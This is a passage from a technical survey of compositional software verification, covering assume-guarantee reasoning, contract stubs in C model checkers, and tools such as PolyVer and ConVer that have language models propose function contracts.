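In the second round, premise 1 passes. After a "send", A allows only a "deliver", and it doesn't allow another "deliver" until the next "send". Input waits for an acknowledgement before it accepts another item, so exactly one delivery follows each input. A still allows some behaviour that Output doesn't have, such as an acknowledgement before anything has been sent. This doesn't make premise 1 fail, because Input doesn't take part in an acknowledgement at that point.

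For the original Output in this example, AGAR and L* both finish with their second assumption, which has two states in each case; the L* result comes from Cobleigh and colleagues' run. Bobaru and colleagues present the example as a saving of two rounds and two states over L*, but that saving appears with the variant of Output that accepts several items in a row. Păsăreanu (2012), in *Automated Compositional Verification*, shows that for this variant AGAR again finishes with its second assumption, which has two states, while L* needs four guesses and four states.

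The difference comes from what each method works towards. A successful assumption A must satisfy L(M2) ⊆ L(A) ⊆ L(A_w). AGAR satisfies the left-hand inclusion from the start and refines A until the right-hand one also holds. L* works towards A_w, which depends on M1, P and the interface but not on what M2 does, so it may spend rounds on distinctions that matter only for some other M2. L* also produces only deterministic machines, in which the current state and the next event determine the next state. AGAR's assumptions can be nondeterministic, which can make them exponentially smaller.

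### Why AGAR is correct and always stops

AGAR stops in one of two ways. If premise 1 passes, both premises are true, so M1 and M2 together satisfy P by the two-premise rule. If a counterexample passes the replay, M1 and M2 can both follow it, so it is a real violation of P.

One of these must eventually happen, because every spurious counterexample leads to a split, and a split adds at least one group. If M2 has n states, AGAR can split at most n − 1 times before every state has its own group. A then allows exactly the interface behaviour of M2, so no spurious counterexample is left. Output has three states, which allows at most two splits, and the channel needs only one.

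The argument rests on three facts about the assumptions that AGAR builds:

- **A always over-approximates M2.** This makes a pass true, because it guarantees premise 2 in every round.
- **Each refinement removes the spurious counterexample.** More exactly, it removes that path through the groups. The same events may survive along another path, and a later split then has to remove them.
- **Each refinement is strictly finer than the last.** The states of M2 are finite in number, so the refinements have to end.

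All three hold because AGAR computes A from M2's states and changes A only by splitting groups. Any of them can fail when a language model rewrites a contract as free text.

Because AGAR skips premise 2, the code that builds its abstraction becomes part of the trusted base, whereas L* stays outside it. Suppose a faulty Output can deliver the same item twice, and a bug in AGAR's abstraction step leaves out the second delivery. Premise 1 would pass as before, and AGAR would report that an unsafe channel is safe. With L*, the check of premise 2 would show that Output can do something A forbids. A tool could guard against this bug by running that check on AGAR's final assumption as well, which would take one extra call to the model checker.

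### How AGAR compares with learning

Bobaru and colleagues compared AGAR with L* on models that included a self-service petrol station, the Chiron graphical user interface and a program that allocates resources on NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers. They first split these systems in the same ways as earlier work on L*, and AGAR matched or outperformed L* in more than half of the cases. It did worse when M2 was much larger than M1, because AGAR builds its assumption from M2.

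They then chose splits that gave the two sides about the same number of states. With these splits, AGAR was faster than L* in 14 of 21 cases, used less memory in 16 and needed smaller assumptions in 16. The counts leave out cases in which both methods ran out of time or memory. Individual results varied widely. On one version of the petrol station with three customers, AGAR finished in 3.4 seconds with an assumption of at most ten states, while L* had reached 294 states when it hit the limit of 30 minutes or one gigabyte of memory. On another version with four customers, L* took 4.7 seconds and AGAR took 192.

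Much of AGAR's lead depends on a setting called alphabet refinement, in which a tool starts with only some of the interface events and adds others as needed. Păsăreanu and colleagues illustrate it with a server that lends a resource to one of two clients at a time. L* learns an assumption with eight states when it uses all eight interface events, but three states are enough when it uses only the four events for granting and returning the resource.

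Leaving out too many events causes false alarms but not false passes. Suppose client 2 receives the resource and returns it before client 1 receives it. If the tool ignores client 2's return, both clients seem to hold the resource at once. The tool has to detect that this counterexample is spurious, add the missing event and start again.

In Păsăreanu's breakdown of the balanced splits, AGAR was faster than L* in all nine cases without alphabet refinement but in only six of the twelve with it. (That makes 15 cases, one more than the published 14.) The evidence therefore favours AGAR over plain L*, but neither method is clearly faster when both use alphabet refinement.

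### Whether splitting beats checking the whole

Computing assumptions is meant to avoid checking the whole system at once, so the more important comparison is with a whole-system check. Cobleigh and colleagues made this comparison on the control software of K9, an experimental NASA Mars rover. Both methods found that the system violated the property. The whole system had 3,630 states, while the largest single check with L* covered 464. But L* took 8.6 seconds and the whole-system check took 0.5, because L* needed many checks to arrive at an assumption. Cobleigh and colleagues expected the memory savings to outweigh the extra time on larger systems.

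Păsăreanu and colleagues later tested this on sixteen cases of increasing size. They applied the two-premise rule repeatedly to separate all the components, and used L* with alphabet refinement to find the assumptions. The whole-system check was faster in fifteen cases, often by a factor of ten or more. The exception was the largest version of the Mars Exploration Rover model, with six users competing for resources. There the whole-system check ran out of memory, while the component-by-component check finished in 92 seconds using 47 megabytes.

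Results like these depend on where the system is split, and a poor split could make the approach look worse than it is. In 2006 Cobleigh, Avrunin and Lori Clarke therefore tried every way of dividing each of their systems into two parts. They used two verifiers and enlarged the systems by adding repeated tasks. Assume-guarantee reasoning could verify a larger system than a whole-system check could in only a few cases, and even then the system was only a few sizes larger. They called the result discouraging, though preliminary. The extended journal version, *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), reports the same finding.

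Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the 2006 results more favourably, saying that for most of the petrol station and Chiron properties, learning performed better than the whole-system check and produced single-state assumptions. The two accounts use different measures. A method can use fewer resources on systems that both methods can handle and still be unable to handle much larger ones. Păsăreanu and colleagues also chose some of the harder properties for their own tests, which may partly explain why splitting did so poorly in those tests.

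These measurements date from 2003 to 2008, but they compare methods on the same machines, and they give little reason to split a finite model that a model checker can search as a whole. They don't show whether splitting helps with systems that no such search can cover, such as the protocols with any number of participants that Dardik and Kang split. Splitting is often the only way to get a proof for such systems, so even a slow search for assumptions can be worthwhile.

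## Replacing a function call by its contract

Ordinary function calls are simpler than the communicating machines of the last two sections because a C function runs only when called, and its caller waits until it returns. Its contract therefore only has to describe the state at the call and at the return. The contract consists of a precondition P, a postcondition Q that may compare the two states, and a frame condition that lists the memory the function may change.

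A verifier can check a caller without the code of the functions it calls by replacing each call with a stub that can behave in any way the contract allows. The stub assigns arbitrary values to the result and to the memory listed in the contract, then keeps only the outcomes that satisfy Q. For example, if Q requires an unsigned result to be below 8, the verifier considers all eight possible results, even if the real function always returns 3.

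### The substitution argument

A safety proof for the caller with the stub carries over to the caller with the real function under two conditions:

1. Whenever the function starts in a state that satisfies P, it causes no error while it runs. If it returns, Q is true and nothing outside the frame has changed.
2. P is true at every call.

Every real run of the caller has a matching run with the stub, so if no run with the stub violates the property, no real run does. Up to the first call, the program with the stub can do whatever the real program does. At the call, P is true, so the real function either never returns, in which case the caller does nothing more, or returns in a state that satisfies Q and differs from the state before the call only within the frame. The stub can return in any such state, including the one the real function produced. The program with the stub can therefore match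 the real program until the next call, where the same reasoning applies.

Sun and colleagues give much the same conditions for BMC-Agent. They add that the component check must cover every execution that the calls can cause. A check that limits loop iterations may not do this.

As with the two-premise rule, it doesn't matter who wrote the contract as long as both conditions hold. The component check covers only the first condition. The verifier has to test the second at every call, so the stub has to include that test.

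### Three ways to write the stub

Verifiers for C build these checks from two commands. `assert(e)` reports an error if any run reaches it with e false. `assume(e)` silently discards every run that reaches it with e false. CBMC is the bounded model checker that PolyVer uses on C code, and its documentation page *Requires and Ensures Clauses* shows how a contract turns into these commands. The component check assumes P, runs the function's body and asserts Q. The stub instead asserts P and assumes Q.

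The order and choice of commands matter. Here are three plausible stubs, where "forget" means replacing values with arbitrary ones and P always refers to the state at the call:

```
Asserting stub:      assert P
                     forget the result and the memory in the frame
                     assume Q

Implication stub:    forget the result and the memory in the frame
                     assume (P implies Q)

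Assuming stub:       assume P
                     forget the result and the memory in the frame
                     assume Q
```

All three stubs behave identically when P is true. When P is false, the asserting stub reports an error. The implication stub lets the run continue with any result, including whatever the real function returns. The assuming stub discards the run, although the real program would continue. This breaks the substitution argument, because the real run no longer has a matching run with the stub. In terms of the two-premise rule, the assuming stub relies on an assumption but omits the premise that should establish it.

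### An index outside the buffer

The difference shows up in a very small program:

```c
unsigned char buf[8];

unsigned get_index(unsigned n) { return n; }

int main(void) {
    unsigned i = get_index(9);
    buf[i] = 1;
}
```

The buffer has positions 0 to 7, so the program's write to `buf[9]` is out of bounds. If the verification method is sound, at least one check must fail whatever the contract. The table gives the results for three contracts that all guarantee a result below 8 but have different preconditions.

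| Precondition | Component check | System check, asserting stub | System check, implication stub | System check, assuming stub |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | fails | passes | passes | passes |
| false | passes vacuously | fails at the call | fails at the buffer | passes vacuously |
| n below 8 | passes | fails at the call | fails at the buffer | passes vacuously |

With no precondition, the contract is wrong. The system check assumes the contract holds and passes with every stub, but the component check fails because `get_index(9)` returns 9. Pirzada and colleagues found a few programs for which ConVer's system check passed while some function kept failing its component check, usually because the language model had written a contract too strong for a loop-heavy function to meet. ConVer rightly doesn't count these programs as verified.

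No call can satisfy the precondition "false". The component check assumes "false", which discards every run, so it passes without examining anything. The asserting stub reports an error at the call. The implication stub puts no limit on the result, so the verifier can choose 9 or 200, and the write to the buffer fails. With the assuming stub, both checks pass and the unsafe program is accepted.

A careful programmer would write the precondition "n below 8", and the component correctly passes its check. The mistake is in `main`, which calls the component with 9. The asserting stub catches the mistake at the call, and the implication stub catches it at the buffer. But the assuming stub discards the program's only run, so again nothing fails. An accurate contract and an ordinary bug in the caller are therefore enough to make the assuming stub produce a false pass.

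Each of the two sound stubs has a drawback. If `main` ignored the result of `get_index(9)`, the program would be safe, but the asserting stub would still reject it because the call breaks the precondition. The implication stub would accept it. However, the implication stub can't detect errors inside the function. If a caller passes a three-byte buffer to `read_u32`, which reads four bytes, and ignores the result, the implication stub accepts the program even though the real function reads past the end of the buffer. The implication stub is sound only if a call that breaks the precondition neither causes an error nor changes memory that the stub treats as unchanged.

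### The definitions in PolyVer and ConVer

Chen and colleagues define PolyVer's abstraction with an implication. One step of their system model can run several procedures in a row. The abstract version of that step allows any change from a state a to a state b where, if a satisfies the first procedure's precondition, b satisfies the last procedure's postcondition. Each procedure's postcondition has to imply the next procedure's precondition, but the definition doesn't require a to satisfy the first precondition.

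Chen and colleagues prove this abstraction sound assuming that procedures are total (they produce a result for every input) and always terminate. A procedure that can crash falls outside the theorem. The assumption is reasonable for a mathematical model, but an untrusted author could exploit it. If a language model gave the precondition "false" to a C function that overruns a buffer, the component check would pass vacuously, because no input satisfies "false". The system check would treat the function's results as arbitrary and would pass if the top-level property didn't depend on them. The paper's worked example avoids this problem because its precondition is "true", so the component check covers every input.

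ConVer's definition needs a closer look. For a call in state s₀, Pirzada and colleagues define the set of states that the stub may return as

abs(P, Q, s₀) = { s | P(s₀) ∧ Q(s₀, s) }.

If P(s₀) is false, this set is empty and no run continues past the call. Taken literally, the formula describes the assuming stub, and a tool built from it alone would accept the unsafe buffer program. The paper's soundness argument assumes that P holds at the call site, but the formula doesn't include a check for this.

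ConVer passes its contracts to ESBMC, a bounded model checker for C, which performs the missing check. According to *Function Contracts*, ESBMC's guide to the feature, the tool first asserts the precondition at the call, then discards the values of the memory listed in the frame condition, and finally assumes the postcondition. This matches the asserting stub, so ConVer is sound on this point, provided the version of ESBMC it ran behaves as the guide describes.

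The assertion protects only the calls that the verifier examines. ESBMC's guide works through a simplified parser for security certificates, in which `main` calls one parsing function and that function calls two others. In four separate commands, the user runs a component check on each of the three functions, with any calls inside it replaced by stubs, and then a system check on `main`. The check on `main` never enters the parsing function, so only that function's own component check tests whether it calls the other two correctly. If a script leaves out that component check, the check on `main` can still pass, but the whole program has not been verified.

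### What the function is allowed to change

So far, `get_index` has affected its caller only through its result. A function can also change memory that its caller uses later, and the frame condition has to list that memory. ESBMC's *Function Contracts and Modular Verification* explains a frame condition on x as "this call may change x and nothing else". Because nothing else can change, everything established about the rest of memory before the call still holds after it.

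It is also the half that can cause a false pass. In this version of the program, the function secretly changes a global variable:

```c
unsigned char buf[8];
unsigned pos = 0;

unsigned get_index(unsigned n) {
    pos = 9;
    return n;
}

int main(void) {
    get_index(3);
    buf[pos] = 1;
}
```

Suppose the contract requires n below 8, promises a result below 8 and has an empty frame. The call satisfies the precondition, and the function satisfies the postcondition. The stub leaves `pos` at 0, so the system check finds only a harmless write to `buf[0]`. The real function changes `pos`, and the program writes to `buf[9]`. The asserting stub also misses this error, because the error is in the frame rather than in P or Q.

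The component check has to catch the omission of `pos` from the frame. *Assigns Clauses*, in the CProver manual, explains that CBMC checks frame conditions by inserting an assertion before every statement that may write to memory. The assertion fails if the target is neither in the frame nor local to the function, so the one before `pos = 9` fails. The check even rejects a statement that assigns an unlisted variable its own current value. Once the contract generator adds `pos` to the frame, the stub gives `pos` an arbitrary value, and the system check fails at `buf[pos]`, where the real error is.

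CBMC and ESBMC handle a missing frame condition differently, but both defaults expose the error. CBMC does not allow the function to change anything outside itself, so the component check fails. ESBMC's stub gives every global variable an arbitrary value, so the system check fails. A frame condition that leaves out only some of the variables the function changes is more dangerous, because catching the error then depends on the component check. The description of that check in ESBMC's guide covers only postconditions, but the page on modular verification includes the frame condition, and Pirzada and colleagues report that ESBMC checks it for ordinary variables.

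A frame that is too wide can produce spurious counterexamples but not false passes, because the stub discards the values of more variables than it needs to. PolyVer has no separate frame condition. Its abstraction discards the value of every variable in the model, and the postcondition has to state which ones keep their values. In Chen and colleagues' train example, one spurious counterexample has a function change a request number from 2 to 10, although the real code never modifies it. The language model then adds to the postcondition that the request stays the same. Discarding values by default is a good choice when the contract's author is untrusted, since an omission from the postcondition leads to a false alarm rather than a false pass. It works only if the model contains every variable that the procedures can write, which Chen and colleagues assume.

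### ConVer's gap for pointers

Pirzada and colleagues report one exception to ConVer's soundness. The ESBMC version they used doesn't support frame conditions on memory reached through a pointer, such as `*p`. ConVer removes these conditions from a contract before it calls the verifier, so nothing checks which memory a function changes through its pointer parameters. ESBMC's guide includes examples with such conditions, so the limitation may not apply to every version.

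A small change to the buffer program shows what could get through:

```c
unsigned char buf[8];

void set_index(unsigned *p) { *p = 9; }

int main(void) {
    unsigned i = 0;
    set_index(&i);
    buf[i] = 1;
}
```

A correct frame condition for `set_index` lists `*p`. If ConVer removes that entry and ESBMC follows its documented rules, `i` keeps the value 0 in the check. If the frame condition is then empty, the stub leaves all variables unchanged. If it is missing altogether, the stub assigns arbitrary values only to global variables, and `i` is local to `main`.

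A more precise postcondition doesn't help in this case, because the system check passes either way while the real program writes outside the buffer. If the postcondition guarantees nothing, `i` is still 0 after the stub, so the verifier checks a write to `buf[0]` and finds no error. If the postcondition accurately states that `*p` is 9 on return, the stub assumes that `i` equals 9 while `i` is still 0. No run satisfies that assumption, so the verifier discards every run and the check passes vacuously.

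Pirzada and colleagues attribute the gap to ESBMC rather than the method, and argue that soundness still holds for the verified portion of each contract. The first point is fair, but the second is less reassuring than it sounds, because a proof about the caller depends on the whole frame. The verifier assumes that the call leaves memory unchanged unless the stub assigns it an arbitrary value. C functions usually return multiple values through pointer parameters, so the gap affects a common style of code. Until a tool closes it, a reviewer should treat a ConVer pass as conditional wherever a function writes through a pointer parameter.

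### Testing for vacuous passes

A pass is vacuous if the verifier had no execution left to check. The usual test is to insert `assert(false)` after the assumptions. Any execution that reaches this assertion makes it fail, so if it passes, the assumptions have ruled out every execution. Sun and colleagues describe this test as a way to confirm that a revised contract in BMC-Agent still allows some execution. BMC-Agent also records a success as inconclusive if the model checker reports that it checked zero conditions.

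Frama-C/WP, a verifier that proves C programs correct by logical deduction, has automated checks called "smoke tests". In *No Smoke without Fire*, Blanchard and colleagues (2024) explain that a proof can succeed because a precondition has turned most of the program into dead code, or because the axioms behind the proof contradict each other. Their tool asserts "false" at selected points in the program and raises an alarm if it can prove any of these assertions. They found that this simple method needed optimisation to work on larger programs.

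A clean smoke test does not prove that the assumptions are consistent, because the deductive prover may have run out of time before it could prove "false". In a discussion on the Frama-C mailing list, David, a user experienced with such checks, noted that on realistic problems it can take considerably longer to show that assumptions can be satisfied than to show that they can't. A bounded model checker gives a clearer answer when it succeeds, because it returns a concrete run that reaches the assertion.

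Where the test is placed also matters. In the first buffer program, a test at the start of `get_index` exposes the precondition "false" but not the problem with "n below 8" and the assuming stub, because a value such as n = 3 satisfies that precondition. A test after the call in `main` exposes both.

Even a well-placed vacuity test shows only that at least one run continues past the call. Suppose `main` passes an arbitrary number from 0 to 15 instead of 9. A stub that assumes the precondition keeps the runs with 0 to 7 and discards those with 8 to 15, which include every unsafe run. The test after the call still passes because some runs remain. The tool therefore has to assert the precondition, since vacuity tests can't make it safe to assume it.

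They remain useful with the asserting stub, because some assumptions have no call at which the tool could assert them. A library function with no callers inside the program can pass its component check with a precondition of "false", and no call will expose the mistake. `main` has no caller in the program either, so no call checks the assumptions at its top. In ESBMC's certificate example, `main` assumes that the input is between 1 and 128 bytes long. If it mistakenly assumed a length both above 128 and at most 128, every assertion after that line would pass.

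## The refinement loop with a language model proposing contracts and code

AGAR computes each assumption from the component it describes, so its assumptions are always valid. A language model instead reads the source code and writes a contract that seems to fit it. The contract may be false, malformed or too weak for the proof, so a tool has to check it and ask the model for another after a failure. PolyVer and ConVer work this way, and their published results show how often a model gets a contract right and what happens when it doesn't.

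### PolyVer's two loops

PolyVer has an inner loop that finds a valid contract for each procedure and an outer loop that makes the contracts strong enough to prove the top-level property.

The inner loop uses counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A learner proposes a candidate that should fit every example seen so far, and a teacher checks it against the full requirement. If the candidate fails, the teacher returns a new example and the learner tries again. In PolyVer, the learner is a language model and the teacher is a verifier for the procedure's language, CBMC for C or Kani for Rust.

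The outer loop is a form of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR). It replaces each procedure with its contract, and the model checker UCLID5 checks the property on the resulting abstract system. If UCLID5 finds a violation, PolyVer tests whether the real procedures could produce it. If they could not, PolyVer returns to the inner loop with the violation as an example of what the contracts must exclude.

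Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a train that asks a controller for permission to pass. The train sends the number of times the controller has already refused it, starting at 0. The controller runs a C procedure, simplified here:

```c
void ProcessQuery(void) {
    if (request < 3) response = rand() % 2;   // grant or refuse at random
    else             response = true;         // always grant
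}
```

The language model needs three attempts at the contract. The precondition is "true" each time.

| Attempt | Postcondition | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The response is true exactly when the request is at least 3 | The component check fails |
| 2 | The request is below 3, or the response is true | The component check passes, but the system check returns a spurious trace |
| 3 | As in attempt 2, and the request keeps its old value | The component check passes, and the contract excludes the spurious trace |

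The first contract wrongly states that the controller refuses every request below 3. CBMC returns a run in which the request is 1 and the response changes from false to true. The contract has to allow this run because the real code can produce it, so PolyVer stores it as a positive example.

Without the component check, this mistake could have led to a false pass. Suppose the first contract had also kept the request fixed. In the abstract system, the controller would always refuse the train at minutes 0, 2 and 4 and let it go at minute 6. Passing takes ten minutes, so UCLID5 would confirm that no train finishes before minute 16. In reality, a train whose first request succeeds finishes at minute 10.

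The second contract is valid but doesn't constrain what happens to the request. UCLID5 therefore returns the trace from the previous section, in which the request changes from 2 to 10 during the call while the response stays true. To test this step, PolyVer uses CBMC to check that `ProcessQuery`, started with request 2 and response true, never ends with request 10 and response true. CBMC proves this, so the step is impossible and the trace is spurious. PolyVer stores the step as a negative example, and the model adds the missing condition.

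PolyVer applies this test to every procedure call in a trace. If any step is impossible, the trace is spurious. If the procedures can perform every step, the trace is a real violation, because each step starts in the state where the previous one ended.

The property in this example, that the train passes within 12 minutes, is false because three refusals delay the train until minute 16. So no set of valid contracts can make the system check pass, and the correct result is a real counterexample.

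### What PolyVer assumes and how well it does

Chen and colleagues state three assumptions under which PolyVer's pass and fail verdicts are both correct. Translating a contract from PolyVer's contract language into C or Rust must preserve its meaning. The C and Rust verifiers must pass a contract exactly when it is valid. UCLID5 must pass the abstract system exactly when it has the property.

These assumptions put the verifiers in the trusted base and leave the language model out. According to a footnote, the model is supposed to write contracts that fit the stored examples, but PolyVer's correctness doesn't depend on whether it does. A model that ignores an example adds another round to the loop but can't cause a false pass.

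A faulty verifier could cause errors beyond the component check, because PolyVer also uses it to dismiss counterexamples. If CBMC wrongly reported that a real step was impossible, PolyVer would treat a real violation as spurious. It would then request a contract that excludes the step, and the same fault in CBMC might let that contract pass.

Chen and colleagues tested PolyVer on 22 small systems written in Lingua Franca, a language for coordinating components, with OpenAI's o1-mini writing the contracts. PolyVer verified all 22. They report that 18 needed only one synthesis round per procedure, although their results table shows 19. In the others, a single hard procedure needed all the extra rounds. Only three systems needed a second system check, so these benchmarks provide little evidence of how well the model repairs a contract that is valid but too weak.

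The procedures were also short, with between 2 and 64 lines of C per system. On a satellite controller with 424 lines, the model had trouble writing a valid contract for one control procedure until the researchers added a comment explaining the procedure's logic. CBMC checks the code and ignores comments, so a misleading comment from a hostile author could waste rounds but couldn't make a false contract pass.

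### ConVer works down from one assertion

ConVer starts from a single assertion in `main`. Its language model proposes a contract for each function that should be just strong enough to prove that assertion. Pirzada and colleagues chose to start from the assertion so that a contract has to capture only what the proof needs, rather than everything the function does.

ConVer prompts the model to weaken a contract after a component failure and to strengthen one after a system failure. (A tool can also remove a component failure by narrowing the precondition, as Sun and colleagues do in BMC-Agent once the new precondition has passed a guard.)

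These repairs can undo each other. If the model weakens a postcondition to satisfy the component check, the system check may fail, and strengthening it again may bring back the original mistake. ConVer therefore runs up to five rounds guided by the latest failures, and then up to five more in which the model also sees the examples collected so far. There are three kinds:

- A positive example is a state that the contract must allow.
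- A negative example is a state that the contract must exclude.
- An implication example links two states, so that a contract that allows the first must also allow the second. For a counter that rises by one, allowing the value 4 could require allowing the value 5.

After a system failure, ConVer also estimates which function's contract contributed most to the failure and directs the model to it. If the first five rounds stop making progress and a function keeps failing, ConVer removes clauses from that function's postcondition until the function passes its component check.

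ConVer labels examples less carefully than PolyVer does. A counterexample to a component check is something the function can actually do, so PolyVer stores it as a positive example. ConVer's published procedure adds every meaningful counterexample to the negative examples, whether it came from the component check or the system check. If the model wrote a contract that excluded a component-check counterexample because of its negative label, the contract would rule out real behaviour and fail again. This can waste refinement rounds but can't produce a false pass.

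ConVer's published algorithms also lack a step like PolyVer's test for spurious traces. ConVer can prove a program safe, but the user can't tell from a failure whether the program has a bug or the contracts are too loose. Its main algorithm still returns "falsified" when it runs out of rounds, although the accompanying text describes the same outcome as inconclusive. "Inconclusive" is correct, because ten failed proof attempts don't refute the assertion. In an automated workflow, the "falsified" label might lead a coding model to rewrite correct code.

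*Quokka* (2025), which uses language models to propose facts about loops, avoids this confusion by allowing three verdicts: proved, refuted and inconclusive. The result is inconclusive if the verifier neither proves the proposed fact nor uses it to refute the program.

### How often ConVer finds a proof

Pirzada and colleagues ran ConVer with three language models. The table shows how many programs passed both the system check and all component checks.

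| Programs | Qwen3.5-Plus | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-OSS 120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 small exercises | 40 | 37 | 43 |
| 17 programs that a language model translated into C | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| 6 programs from a certificate parser | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 11 recursive or loop-heavy programs | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| 24 large programs that a conversion tool translated into C | 11 | 12 | 15 |

The success rate is 82% to 96% on the small exercises but only 33% to 50% on the certificate parser, which uses pointers heavily. The gap for memory that a function changes through a pointer also applies to all the passes.

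The 24 large programs are the best test of whether contracts help. Each has about 2,000 to 4,300 lines, because the C version includes the code that runs a Lingua Franca system. Without contracts, ESBMC verified 10 of them within the ten-minute limit. ConVer's best configuration verified 15, and its weakest verified 11. In these runs, the model first wrote deliberately loose contracts for complex functions, and ConVer replaced them with precise ones wherever it could verify the precise version. PolyVer's 22 out of 22 came from much shorter versions of similar programs, so it isn't comparable with ConVer's 15 out of 24.

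All these figures measure how often ConVer finds a proof. Measuring how often it accepts an unsafe program would require programs with known bugs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated 24 Lingua Franca systems into C, and Pirzada and colleagues excluded seven of the translations because the model had introduced logic errors and verification failed. It is mildly reassuring that verification rejected these faulty programs, but the researchers didn't set out to test this.

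As with PolyVer, the first contracts usually decided the outcome. Among the small exercises that ConVer verified, 93% to 95% needed only one round.

Pirzada and colleagues also repeated the small exercises without example feedback. With feedback, GPT-OSS verified 43 programs instead of 41 and Qwen 40 instead of 39, but Haiku verified 37 instead of 39. Haiku more often wrote contracts with syntax errors, and ConVer stored the resulting error messages as negative examples. The model then avoided the wording of the failed contract without fixing the cause. ConVer also stored some counterexamples that it couldn't decode, though its design is supposed to filter them out, and these gave the model no usable information. This is a plausible explanation for Haiku's lower count, but each configuration ran only once, so a difference of two programs could be chance.

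Another four or five small programs passed only the system check. Counting them as successes would have raised ConVer's score but made it meaningless as evidence of safety.

*Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026), which shares some authors with ConVer, gives a clearer picture of which mistakes models make. It tests a later tool, SCRIBE, with three newer models on 51 small programs and six certificate-parser functions. SCRIBE found usable contracts for 36 to 40 of the small programs and three to five of the parser functions. The models and tasks differ from ConVer's, so the higher parser score doesn't show that the method improved.

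Component checks passed in 75% to 82% of SCRIBE's attempts, while checks of the calling code passed in 93% to 98%. Whenever SCRIBE revised a postcondition, it was to weaken one that was too strong. These results, like the ConVer programs that passed only the system check, suggest that language models tend to write postconditions that are stronger than the function's code satisfies. A tool that skipped the component check would accept these contracts.

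### Why the loop may never end

The proof that AGAR always stops relies on three facts: the assumption always over-approximates the component, each refinement removes the spurious counterexample, and each refinement is strictly finer than the last. Having a language model write the contracts affects each of these facts differently.

A contract that passes the component check allows everything the real function can do, so the model's mistakes can't invalidate a pass.

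A tool can check whether a new contract still allows a spurious step by substituting the values from the stored example into the contract. When `request` is 2 before the call and 10 after it, and `response` is true, the second `ProcessQuery` contract is true, so it allows the step, and the third is false. Before calling a verifier, the tool can reject any proposal that allows the step. PolyVer's published algorithm shows the examples to the model but has no separate check to enforce them.

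Enforcing the examples would also stop the loop from returning to a set of contracts it has already rejected. A contract that fails its component check excludes a positive example, and a set of contracts that fails on a spurious trace allows a negative one. Each rejected set therefore conflicts with an example that its own failure produced.

But nothing forces the model to make useful progress. It could add a clause that rules out only a change in the request from 2 to 10, rather than any change. The next spurious trace might change the request from 2 to 11, and the one after that from 2 to 12. Each contract would be valid and exclude one more impossible step, but a 32-bit request has about 4.3 billion possible values, so the loop could run for billions of iterations.

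When Chen and colleagues replaced the language model with symbolic solvers, which are designed to produce contracts that fit the stored examples, the solvers went through many rounds and never finished on most benchmarks. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the solvers seeing only the examples and not the procedure's code. The language model can read the code and guess the general rule, so it usually does much better in practice, though with weaker guarantees.

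### Pruning and inlining

A limit on the number of rounds ends the loop but leaves the user without a verdict. Another option is to ask the model once for many candidate clauses, and then only remove clauses. Flanagan and Leino introduced this method in Houdini, a tool for Java programs. Houdini generated candidates with simple heuristics, and the verifier ESC/Java confirmed or refuted them, according to *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Generate Verifiable Specifications* (2024).

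Two small functions show how the pruning works:

```c
unsigned clamp(unsigned n) { return n < 8 ? n : 7; }
unsigned next(unsigned n)  { return clamp(n + 1); }
```

Suppose a model proposes two postconditions for `clamp`, that the result is below 8 and that it equals n. It also proposes two for `next`, that the result is below 8 and that it equals n + 1. In each round, the tool assumes all the remaining postconditions for `clamp` when it checks `next`.

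1. In the first round, "the result equals n" fails for `clamp`, because `clamp(9)` returns 7. Both clauses for `next` pass, but "the result equals n + 1" passes only because the tool assumed the false clause.
2. The tool removes the false clause and checks again. Now "the result equals n + 1" fails for `next`.
3. After the tool removes that clause too, both functions still guarantee a result below 8, and both checks pass.

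Each round before the last removes at least one clause, so the process must end. With twenty clauses there are more than a million possible subsets, but at most twenty removals. The surviving clauses are enough to prove that a caller can safely use `next(i)` as an index into an eight-byte buffer, but not that `next(3)` is 4, although this is true. When a proof needs that fact, pruning stops without one, and the tool needs new candidates.

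Kamath, Senthilnathan and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Inductive Loop Invariants using Large Language Models*, used this method on loop invariants proposed by a language model. They asked the model for up to 15 answers, pooled all the clauses and pruned the pool, with at most one verifier call per clause. This can succeed even if every answer is wrong, as long as the answers together contain the right clauses. An untrusted model is well suited to proposing the clauses because false ones only add verification time.

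The tool must keep only clauses that the verifier has proved. *Hybrid Mechanical and Agentic Specification Inference* (2026) summarises Houdini as keeping the candidates that a verifier could not refute, which is safe only if the verifier proves every candidate it doesn't refute. If the verifier times out on a clause, it has neither proved nor refuted it, so the tool must remove the clause.

If a function's contract keeps failing, the tool can also drop the contract and use the function's real body in the system check. Inlining the body rules out spurious behaviour from that function and corresponds to the last stage of AGAR, when every state has its own group. A program with n functions needs at most n such replacements, though the final check may then be the whole-program check that contracts were meant to avoid.

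One step of ConVer removes failed contracts and reruns the system check with the remaining ones, but its algorithm doesn't specify what replaces the functions left without contracts. A tool could use each function's real body, or a stub that may return anything and change any memory the function can reach. SCRIBE uses such stubs for functions at a chosen call depth and doesn't analyse deeper functions. Replacing a function with a stub hides any errors inside it, so a proof of memory safety would still need a separate check of the body.

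### When the code changes too

A component check may fail because the code is wrong, in which case the tool should change the code, not the contract. *Assume, Guarantee or Repair* (Frenkel, Grumberg and colleagues, 2022) combines both kinds of change in one loop. Its method, AGR, uses L* to search for an assumption about a component M2. If it finds a real violation, it repairs M2 and continues the search. The other component, M1, and the property P stay fixed.

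In the example, M2 reads a password, requires it to have at least four digits, and sends it to M1. M1 doubles the number as a toy form of encryption and sends it back. P requires, among other things, that the encrypted number stay below 2⁶⁴, so a password of 2⁶³ violates P.

AGR writes the steps of the violation as a formula, in which x is the password in M2 and y is the number in M1:

x > 999, y = 2x, y ≥ 2⁶⁴

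It then looks for a condition on x alone under which no value of y satisfies the formula. A solver returns x < 2⁶³, and AGR adds this condition to M2. This repair rules out passwords that are too large, and in the next round AGR proves that the repaired system satisfies P.

Frenkel and colleagues compare the new condition to an `assume` statement. Writing the repair that way in real C code would be dangerous, because an `assume` has no effect in the finished program, which would still accept the large password. The repair has to be an ordinary test that rejects the password when the program runs.

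AGR doesn't have to restart L* after a repair. L* never recorded a trace as allowed if the trace, combined with M1, violates P, so a repair that removes only such traces leaves its earlier answers correct. This argument doesn't cover two of AGR's repair strategies, which can also remove harmless traces. The argument would also fail if a repair could change M1 or P, because a previously harmless trace might then cause a violation.

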